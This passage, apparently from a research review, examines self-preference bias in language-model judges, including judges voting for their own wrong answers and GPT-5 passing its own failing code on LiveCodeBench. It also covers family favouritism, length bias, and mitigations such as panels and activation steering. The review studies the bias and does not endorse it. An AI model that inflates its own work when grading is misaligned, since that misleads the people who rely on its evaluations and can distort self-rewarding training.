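| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. The three DeepSeek models in the table ranged from strongly favoring their own answers to favoring other models' answers.

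Subtracting the baseline $\rho_0$ corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, which Yang, Hu and colleagues say it removes. By their definition, either answer in a third-party pair can be the target, so a taste that decides the pair raises the count only when the preferred answer is the target. $\rho_0$ therefore comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that likes long answers from anyone, and writes long answers itself, would still get a positive $\beta$.

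A $\beta$ near zero can also mean that the judge's verdicts depended little on the content of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B has $\beta=-0.001$, but its baseline is 0.007, so its verdict changed with the order of the answers in roughly 99% of third-party pairs. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict in both orders in only about a fifth of them.

"Equal quality" is approximate too. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 allowed between two "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. Errors in judging which answers are equal would add noise to $\beta$, and they would bias it if GPT-5 and Gemini systematically undervalued a strength of a particular judge's answers.

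### Another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are just bad at grading questions they got wrong. The usual test takes questions that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly, and records how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer over the reference answer. Roytburg and colleagues then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asked the judge again. If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should be just as likely to vote for the wrong answer after the swap.

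For a given question, let $v(y)$ be the probability that the judge votes for answer $y$ over the reference answer. With $y_{\text{own}}$ as the judge's own losing answer and $y_{\text{other}}$ as the third model's, the excess is

$$\Delta=v(y_{\text{own}})-v(y_{\text{other}}).$$

The researchers averaged over the other models when several had also lost to the reference. They presented each pair in both orders and tested whether the mean of $\Delta$ was above zero.

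Their case for the swap starts from a decomposition. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one, $I$ its average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $L$ the same when it is better. The judge's overall vote for itself, minus the share it deserves, is then

$$(1-a)\,I-a\,(1-L).$$

The two terms, undeserved credit and missed merit, can cancel. With $a=0.5$, $I=0.3$ and $L=0.7$, the total is zero even though the judge is often wrong in both directions. A judge can therefore give itself a good deal of undeserved credit and still have a DBG score near zero. Using $I$ alone avoids the cancellation but counts every mistake about a losing answer as self-preference, so $I$ needs a control.

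Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including both of those by Chen and colleagues. The results table has 54 rows, each for one judge on one dataset. These nine show the range:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer (%) | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
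| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code (MBPP+) | 25.8 | +10.3 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5 | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation (German to English) | 42.4 | +3.1 | 690 |
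| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B's DBG score of 41.7 points came from guessing. It voted for losing answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's.

Across the table, 28 of the 54 rows keep a statistically significant excess, and 21 have an excess of zero or below. The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two ways. In the abstract it refers to the results that stay significant, while in the introduction it is the average share of measured self-preference that judges' uncertainty accounts for. In the full results table, 89.6% is the mean percentage drop from the judge's raw vote for its own losing answer to the excess, over the 50 rows outside the two sets of news summaries. A negative excess counts as a drop of more than 100% (167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU), so the mean is not a share. In those 50 rows, judges gave their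 own losing answers an average vote of 39%, and the average excess was 5 percentage points.

A large percentage drop is also unsurprising, because the raw vote includes every mistake a judge makes about a losing answer. A judge with no self-preference that errs 40% of the time would show a drop of 100%. The bias is therefore measured by the excess in points, while the percentage drop measures how misleading the raw vote was.

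The control depends on the stand-in models' losing answers being comparable to the judge's own. Worse answers would inflate the excess, and better ones would hide it. Across judges and datasets, the win rates of judges and their stand-ins correlated at 0.85, and leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family changed little. The match is weakest for news summaries, where GPT-5 decided which summary was worse. GPT-4's stand-ins for that task included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, both newer than GPT-4, and even their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

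A judge might also find its own wrong answer more convincing than a different wrong answer. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning around it differed. For the three judges with the largest average excess on mathematics, knowledge and code, the excess was still between 8 and 13 points, so agreement with the wrong answer can't fully explain it.

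### Rubrics and small error rates

All of the tests above compared two answers side by side. Pombal and colleagues instead had twelve judges grade one another's answers against rubrics on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 unit tests, and the judges had to predict whether a program would pass each test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of which are subjective.

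Their ratio divides a judge's rate of wrongly passing its own failures by its rate of wrongly passing those of unrelated models. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, mostly between 1.03 and 1.3, but only two were clearly distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on 7 wrongly passed failures out of 32.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and as judge GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of these, or 38%. It wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was 20. Even so, 97% of its verdicts were correct, because its programs seldom fail a test.

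| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures wrongly passed (%) | Others' failures wrongly passed (%) | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 | 36 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 | −1 |

A ratio is very sensitive to a small denominator. If GPT-5 had wrongly passed 3.8% of other models' failures, its ratio would have been 10, even if it had treated its own programs exactly the same. The ratio also ranks some models differently than the gap in percentage points does. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looks far more biased than Llama 4 Maverick by ratio but slightly less biased by the gap. GPT-5 looks the most biased by both measures.

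GPT-5's failures may simply be harder to spot, because a strong model's program tends to fail on an obscure case, while a weak model's may fail on everything. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted programs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. Among the hardest programs with enough data, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. They also compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, each with a wide margin of error. Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the original ratio of 20, but GPT-5 still passes its own failures several times as often as other models' failures. Some of the remaining difference may also be due to difficulty, since a fault can be harder to spot in one program than in another that fails the same test.

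HealthBench has no program to check whether verdicts are correct, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Several judges graded their own answers more harshly than others' answers, with ratios of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The vote probably understates self-preference, because it includes a judge from every family. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

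They also calculated the effect on final scores out of 100. For each judge, they took the score it gave a model, subtracted the reference score, and then subtracted the judge's average leniency towards all models. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6, while Gemma 3 12B lowered its own by 2.1. GPT-5 led the benchmark by about 8 points on the reference scores, so its self-preference could not account for its first place. The lower-ranked Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B were within 1.5 points of one another, and a bias of this size could easily reorder them.

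Judges favored their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. The bias was also slightly larger on criteria that deduct points for a fault.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to let several judges vote. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of a panel made up of the largest judge from each of five families. On GPT-5's LiveCodeBench programs, the ratio fell from 20 with GPT-5 judging alone to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 1.8 to 1.3, and for Llama 4 Maverick from 1.3 to 0.5. On IFEval most ratios fell a little, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

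The panel's remaining 4.2 also helps to interpret the original 20. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so the panel can wrongly pass a GPT-5 program only if at least two judges from other developers also pass it. Those judges didn't write the program, so their votes suggest that some of GPT-5's failures are hard to see. Judges also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. On criteria that every model had failed, where any pass is an error, the judges' verdicts still agreed beyond chance on both IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

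It is less clear how to choose the panel's members. Pombal and colleagues conclude that using accurate judges reduces the bias most, and that using judges from different model families matters less. They base this on a regression over 2,497 possible panels. The regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the ratio of the panel's vote, so it provides little evidence about which panel would vote most fairly. More accurate panels have higher averages, which fits the result for GPT-5, the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and the one with the highest ratio.

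### How much survives, and for which judges

In the 28 rows where Roytburg and colleagues still found a significant excess, it ranges from 1 to 23 points and averages 10. Selecting only the significant rows inflates that average somewhat, because it favors rows where chance raised the estimate. An excess of that size could still swing a close contest between models. Its effect on self-rewarding training is harder to predict, because a bonus applied equally to all of the judge's own answers cancels out, and these tests don't measure whether some of those answers get a larger bonus than others.

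Among the Qwen2.5 models, the excess grows with size. On MMLU it was 3, 10, 13, 17 and 19 points for models of 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval it was around zero for models of up to 3 billion parameters and reached 12 points at 32 billion. *Beyond the Surface* found the opposite trend because it used a different measure, the DBG score. Small models got high DBG scores by guessing, and large ones could get low scores because underrating some of their own answers offset overrating others. Qwen2.5-14B had a DBG score of 2 points on AlpacaEval, but an excess of 9 against the same opponent. The rise with size is not universal, since neither Gemma 2 model had a significant excess on MMLU or mathematics.

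The studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it cut Qwen2.5-7B's votes for its own wrong mathematics answers from 57% to 19%. But reasoning makes a judge more accurate about everyone's answers, so that rate would fall even if self-preference stayed the same. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for other models' wrong answers, found that reasoning lowered the excess for all five judges on MMLU but raised it for three of the five on mathematics. Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement on IFEval when they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

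Even the direction of the bias can change with the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference *against* its own answers in the equal-quality comparisons of Yang, Hu and colleagues, yet it was too lenient with its own code on LiveCodeBench and roughly neutral on HealthBench. Gemma 3 12B strongly favored its own answers in the equal-quality comparisons but was close to neutral on all three rubric benchmarks. The format may explain part of the difference. When Pombal and colleagues gave the same open-weight judges the same IFEval criteria in different formats, self-preference was clearly stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or single scores. In the equal-quality comparisons, a judge's general taste in writing can also count as self-preference or its opposite. A judge that dislikes its own usual style, whoever writes in it, would show the same preference against its own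 answers as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

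## Experiments on why judges favour familiar text

After Roytburg and colleagues corrected for the mistakes judges make on wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, judges still gave their own losing answers about five percentage points more support than those of other models. Researchers have proposed three explanations for preferences like this. A judge might recognize and reward its own writing. It might favor text that it finds predictable, which includes most of what it writes. Or it might react to a label naming the author, although a label can't explain a preference in tests that hide authorship.

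### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one of them the model's own. They asked each model which summary it had written and, in a separate prompt, which it preferred. They turned the probabilities of the two possible replies into scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. On XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference.

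The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using up to 500 articles, and checked whether its preference for them changed too. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one.

| Training of GPT-3.5 (tested on XSUM) | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| Own summaries, 10 articles | 0.674 | 0.657 |
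| Own summaries, 500 articles | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Own summaries, 500 articles from another dataset | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| Longer summary | 0.572 | 0.567 |
| More vowels | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| More readable summary | 0.405 | 0.399 |

Preference rose with recognition, and the effect carried over between datasets. But the two scores nearly match in the control rows too, where the training had nothing to do with authorship. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on length using the other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, and tested it there, its recognition score fell to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19. Panickssery and colleagues take the controls as support for their hypothesis because the controls fall on the same line. A simpler reading is that training taught the model to look for one feature and reply "1" or "2" accordingly, and it kept doing so whichever question came next. The two prompts are almost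 identical apart from that question. The scores would then correlate because the model gave the same reply to both questions.

A model's preference for a text could also lead it to claim that text as its own. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked ten models to find their own answer among several. They found no consistent recognition, and the models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best. If a model chooses this way, its recognition and preference scores will correlate even if recognition has no effect on grading. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't establish a cause.

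Many models are also poor at recognizing their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models judged whether a text was their own with less than 90% accuracy, the study's baseline. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 could recognize its own text, but the base version, which had no chat training, barely could. Both versions used length as a cue when it varied. The base version wrongly associated shorter texts with itself, while the chat version correctly associated longer texts with itself. Some apparent self-recognition may therefore be a guess based on length.

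### Predictable text

A judge can favour predictable text without recognising its author, so the preference should extend to text by other models. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. They grouped the answer pairs by difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group.

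Four of the six models with available perplexities (Koala, oasst-pythia and two sizes of Vicuna) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Their preference looked much the same whether or not they had written one of the answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may be better on average, and human votes reflect some of that difference in quality.

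However, a preference for predictable text is evidently not always enough to produce self-preference. The model oasst-pythia favored predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, but by Wataoka and colleagues' measure it slightly underrated its own answers.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, which gives a bias score of 0.52. That score probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. When one side is usually better, votes for the other side are more likely to be close calls or mistakes, so even a fair judge would agree with them less often.

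Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in rubric grading was related to self-recognition and output length, but less closely to perplexity. They suggest that self-preference is stronger in pairwise comparison because a judge can more easily identify its own answer when it sees both. Recognition may therefore explain self-preference, but seeing both answers would also make differences in predictability easier to detect.

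### Four families judging one another

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference and predictability in the same experiment. They used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared answers to 194 prompts from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own output, so any family preference was for a different model from the judge's family.

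For each comparison, the two candidates shared one unit of support. An answer that won in both orders received all of it, and if the winner changed with the order, each answer received half. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gave family $c$. It has three parts:

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}.$$

The term $b_c$ is how strongly judges in general support family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from judge $j$. Family preference is a positive $\gamma_{ff}$, meaning that the judge from family $f$ gives its own family extra support.

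An obvious way to measure it is to compare the judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. If each judge's results form a row in a table, this comparison stays within one row. But each judge's four averages must add up to 2, so if one family gets more, the others get less. The comparison works out as

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\frac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}),$$

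which includes $b_f$, the general strength of the family's answers. A judge whose family writes good answers looks biased even if it treats every family fairly.

Awuni and colleagues instead compared judges on the same family's answers, which means reading down a column:

$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

The strength term cancels because every judge in the comparison is grading the same family's answers.

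| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Difference within the row (points) | Corrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The Qwen judge seems strongly biased and the Yi judge fair by the row measure, but they have the same bias by the corrected measure. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and the row measure correlated with answer strength at 0.95 across the four families.

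The average corrected lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Smaller judges running at higher numerical precision gave a lift of 6.6 points. The lift depends on the panel, and drops to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The estimate may also be too low, because the order of the texts changed the winner in 55% of the paired comparisons, and counting those cases as equal support for both texts hides any preference.

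The correction removes the general strength of a family's answers, but it still treats the other judges as the standard. A Qwen judge might notice real merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. Adding those verdicts to the regression hardly changed the family coefficient on the matched data, from 0.370 to 0.382. That makes differences in quality a less likely explanation, though annotators who disagree on a third of comparisons could miss small differences.

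### How much predictability explains

Text from the judges' own family was much more predictable to them. Its average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for text from other families. These values correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Awuni and colleagues then added the difference in log-probability between the two answers to their regression. The family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Belonging to the judge's family now raised an answer's odds of support by about 12%, down from about 35%. The remaining family effect was statistically significant.

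Similarity between text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, was not a significant predictor (*p* = 0.91). This measure captures only broad similarity in meaning and style. Judges could still be reacting to features it doesn't isolate, such as lists, formatting or hedging.

The 61% drop shows that predictability and family preference go together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Models trained on similar data may both find each other's text predictable and have similar standards for a good answer, without the predictability producing the preference. Better answers may also be more predictable to a judge that knows the subject. The 61% isn't a share of the effect either, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a new variable is added. The researchers also measured log-probability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, which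 may understate or overstate predictability's role. A causal test would make answers more or less predictable while keeping their quality the same.

More recent models also favour answers from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. There were two models each from the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The two models in a family ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than models from other families did.

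According to the paper, this analysis can't separate preference for a model's own answers from preference for its family's, because the family average includes both. But if both averages give the eight models equal weight, they can be solved together. Let $o$ be how many places higher the author ranks an answer than judges from other families do, and let $s$ be the same for the author's sibling. Then

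$$\frac{o+s}{2}=1.27\qquad\text{and}\qquad o-\frac{s}{7}=1.22,$$

which gives $o\approx1.4$ and $s\approx1.2$. The sibling favored the answer almost as much as the author did. If judges rewarded only text that they correctly recognized as their own, $s$ would be close to zero. The result fits either a preference for the family's style or shared medical opinions. Physicians had not finished rating the answers, so some of these preferences may also have been correct.

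### A stated author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated authorship from writing style. They gave ten models a list of 200 story ingredients, each already written as a sentence, and asked each model 30 times to choose 20 of them for a story. Although the choices contained none of the model's own prose, a simple classifier could identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

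The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. When the selections had no labels, seven models gave their own a higher average score than the others'. But most judges agreed on which models' selections scored higher, and two judges barely distinguished between selections. After the researchers excluded those two judges and adjusted for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

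Next, they told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, while the true author made almost no difference:

| True author | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

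Six judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label, compared with their unlabelled scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10. It raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores, so it didn't simply make judges more generous.

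The unlabeled test by Chae and colleagues is weak evidence about whether judges favor predictable text. They argue that it counts against familiarity as an explanation, because the judges' own choices should have been familiar to them. But every selection used sentences from the same list, and the study didn't measure how predictable the selections were to the judges. A judge could favor its own phrasing in an essay and still have no preference among combinations of someone else's sentences.

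Ansari and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they showed judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The wording may explain the difference, because a model may not identify "GPT-5.6 Sol" as itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. Model names also carry reputations that can help or hurt an answer. The medical judges had full answers to compare, while the story judges had fewer differences to go on and may have relied more on the label.

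The effect of source labels also varied in older experiments. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. A label can therefore change a verdict, but most of the preference in the medical study was present without one.

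### Disguising the author

If recognition causes self-preference, making an answer harder to recognize should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. A judge saw its own wrong answer next to another model's correct one, each with a short explanation. A separate model had replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

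This small change made judges more likely to choose the correct answer. The results for four of the judges also show how much bias remained:

| Judge | Chose the correct answer, before → after (%) | Recognized its own answer, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

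Three of the four models still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Recognition also does a poor job of explaining the differences between the models. Mistral-Small rarely recognized its own answer, yet it chose that answer over a correct one as often as the models that were much better at recognizing theirs. It also improved the most, although its recognition hardly changed.

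Lower quality is unlikely to explain why the synonyms changed the judge's verdicts. Human raters compared 500 original explanations with their edited versions and found no difference in quality, and the edits changed verdicts less when the judge was grading two other models' answers. But these checks don't show whether the judge was recognising its own text or favouring text it found predictable. An unexpected synonym makes a model's text less predictable to that model, and this would probably matter less to a judge that hadn't written the text.

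Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and self-preference rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once both had the same style, which adds shared belief to the three original explanations. Rewriting may also have damaged the correct answer, because the judge had got the question wrong. The human quality check focused on the synonym edits and may not have caught this.

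Another test swapped the explanations. Each judge chose between the wrong option it had originally preferred, now with the other model's explanation, and the correct option, now with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, while the two weaker ones moved towards their original mistake. Stronger models may therefore give more weight to style than to their own beliefs about which option is correct. The stronger models may also have written more convincing explanations, which any judge would have preferred.

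Changing the style of code affected some judges more than others. Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one 39% of the time, and 50% after a separate model rewrote the faulty program in a different style. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 37%. The synonym method also made some judges less accurate overall. When the researchers included cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

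### Changing the judge from inside

Another approach changes the judge instead of the text. While a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called activations. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to them to push the model towards a different behavior. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used it on Llama-3.1-8B, which was comparing its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. In one version, the added list was the judge's average activations when it chose fairly minus its average activations when it wrongly chose its own summary. In the other, they searched for a list that would reverse the judge's biased choices.

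The researchers used the majority vote of three other models to decide which summary was better, then counted how many of the judge's choices each method reversed. For comparison, they retrained the judge with DPO.

| Method (authors hidden when building the steering) | Wrong votes for itself reversed (%) | Correct votes for itself reversed (%) | Correct votes for the other summary reversed (%) |
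|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, average difference | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Steering, optimized | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |

Both kinds of steering reversed nearly all the wrong votes for the judge's own summary, but they also reversed many correct votes. The average-difference version reversed most votes for the judge's own summary, right or wrong, so it seems to have pushed the judge away from its own summary without making it better at judging quality. DPO corrected fewer wrong votes but reversed far fewer correct ones. A written reminder about self-preference corrected no wrong votes.

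Some of the votes counted as wrong may have been right. Human reviewers agreed with the three models' verdicts 80% of the time overall and 44% of the time in the cases counted as unjustified self-preference. Steering may therefore have reversed many choices that people would also have made.

The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The activations came from cases where the judge chose itself and cases where it chose the other model, and those cases could differ in recognition, predictability or opinion. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* found a direction in the activations that makes a model more or less likely to claim a text as its own. A more direct test would be to steer along that direction and check whether grades change while the answers' perplexity stays the same.

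### Predictions for a loop

The explanations make different predictions about what happens as a generator and its judge become more alike.

If self-recognition causes the bias, an outside judge will overrate the generator more as it wrongly classifies more of the generator's answers as its own. The effect should level off once the judge classifies nearly all of them this way, because they then all receive the same bonus. In self-rewarding training, a bonus shared by all the candidates cancels out, so recognition matters only if the judge recognizes some of them more readily than others.

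A judge's preference for predictable text can still affect which answers win when one model writes them all, because some answers are always more typical of that model than others. In the regression by Awuni and colleagues, being one standard deviation more predictable would raise an answer's expected support from 50% to about 53.6%. If that effect were causal and stayed fixed, the share of predictable answers in the earlier two-answer example would rise from 50% to 55% after three rounds and about 67% after ten. If training on the winning answers also made such answers more predictable to the judge, its preference for them would grow and their share would rise faster.

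The effect of a label doesn't depend on how similar the models are. If a self-refinement prompt describes every draft as the model's own, the bonus from the label cancels too when the drafts are compared. The model might still stop revising too early, because the label could make a poor draft seem good enough. Removing the label should remove this effect.

If the judge favours the generator's answers because the two models share beliefs, it will accept more of the generator's mistakes as the models become more similar. The style of the answers may not change, and disguising which model wrote them wouldn't help. Researchers could test for this by having an unrelated model rewrite saved answers from each round, then having a frozen copy of the judge grade both versions. If rewriting removes the overrating without changing the quality of the answers, style is the likely cause. If the judge still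 overrates the same wrong answers, it probably shares the generator's mistakes.

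## Tests of judges' preferences for length, fluency and formatting

When one model writes every candidate in a loop, a judge that favors that model raises every score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But a judge that prefers long, polished or heavily formatted answers can still push answers in that direction, even if it treats all models alike, because the candidates differ in these features.

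### Padding and truncation

A judge that gives a short answer a low score may be penalizing missing content, which is usually right. It may instead be penalizing concision, even though the short answer contains everything the long one does. Or it may be rewarding filler in the longer answer. Here are four answers to the question of how to boil an egg and keep the yolk soft:

| Version | Answer | Words |
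|---|---|---|
| Full | Put the egg in boiling water for six minutes, then cool it in cold water to stop the cooking. | 19 |
| Truncated | Put the egg in boiling water for six minutes. | 9 |
| Condensed | Boil six minutes, then chill to stop the cooking. | 9 |
| Padded | Soft-boiled eggs are a popular breakfast, and many people enjoy making them at home. Put the egg in boiling water for six minutes, then cool it in cold water to stop the cooking. | 33 |

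A judge that prefers the full answer to the truncated one may be responding to the missing step or just to length. A judge that prefers the full answer to the condensed one penalizes concision, and one that prefers the padded answer to the full one rewards filler. Comparing the condensed and truncated answers is the clearest test of whether a judge responds to content, because both have nine words.

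*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges with padded and truncated answers. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers with elaboration but no new facts, raising their average length from 64 to 178 words. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one.

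| Judge | Padding score, minimal prompt | Padding score, with reasoning | Padding score, with reasoning and rubric | Picked the complete answer over the truncated one, minimal prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100 |

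With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one but had no clear preference for padding, which suggests they were responding to content. For Llama and the two Gemini models, the truncation result is ambiguous, because a judge that favors length would also choose the complete answer.

The evidence for Soumik's description of Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concision is weak. Its score of −0.12 means it picked the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs. The standard error of such a score is up to 0.14, and the score turned positive under both other prompts. Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't reduce the preference for length in any of the five judges.

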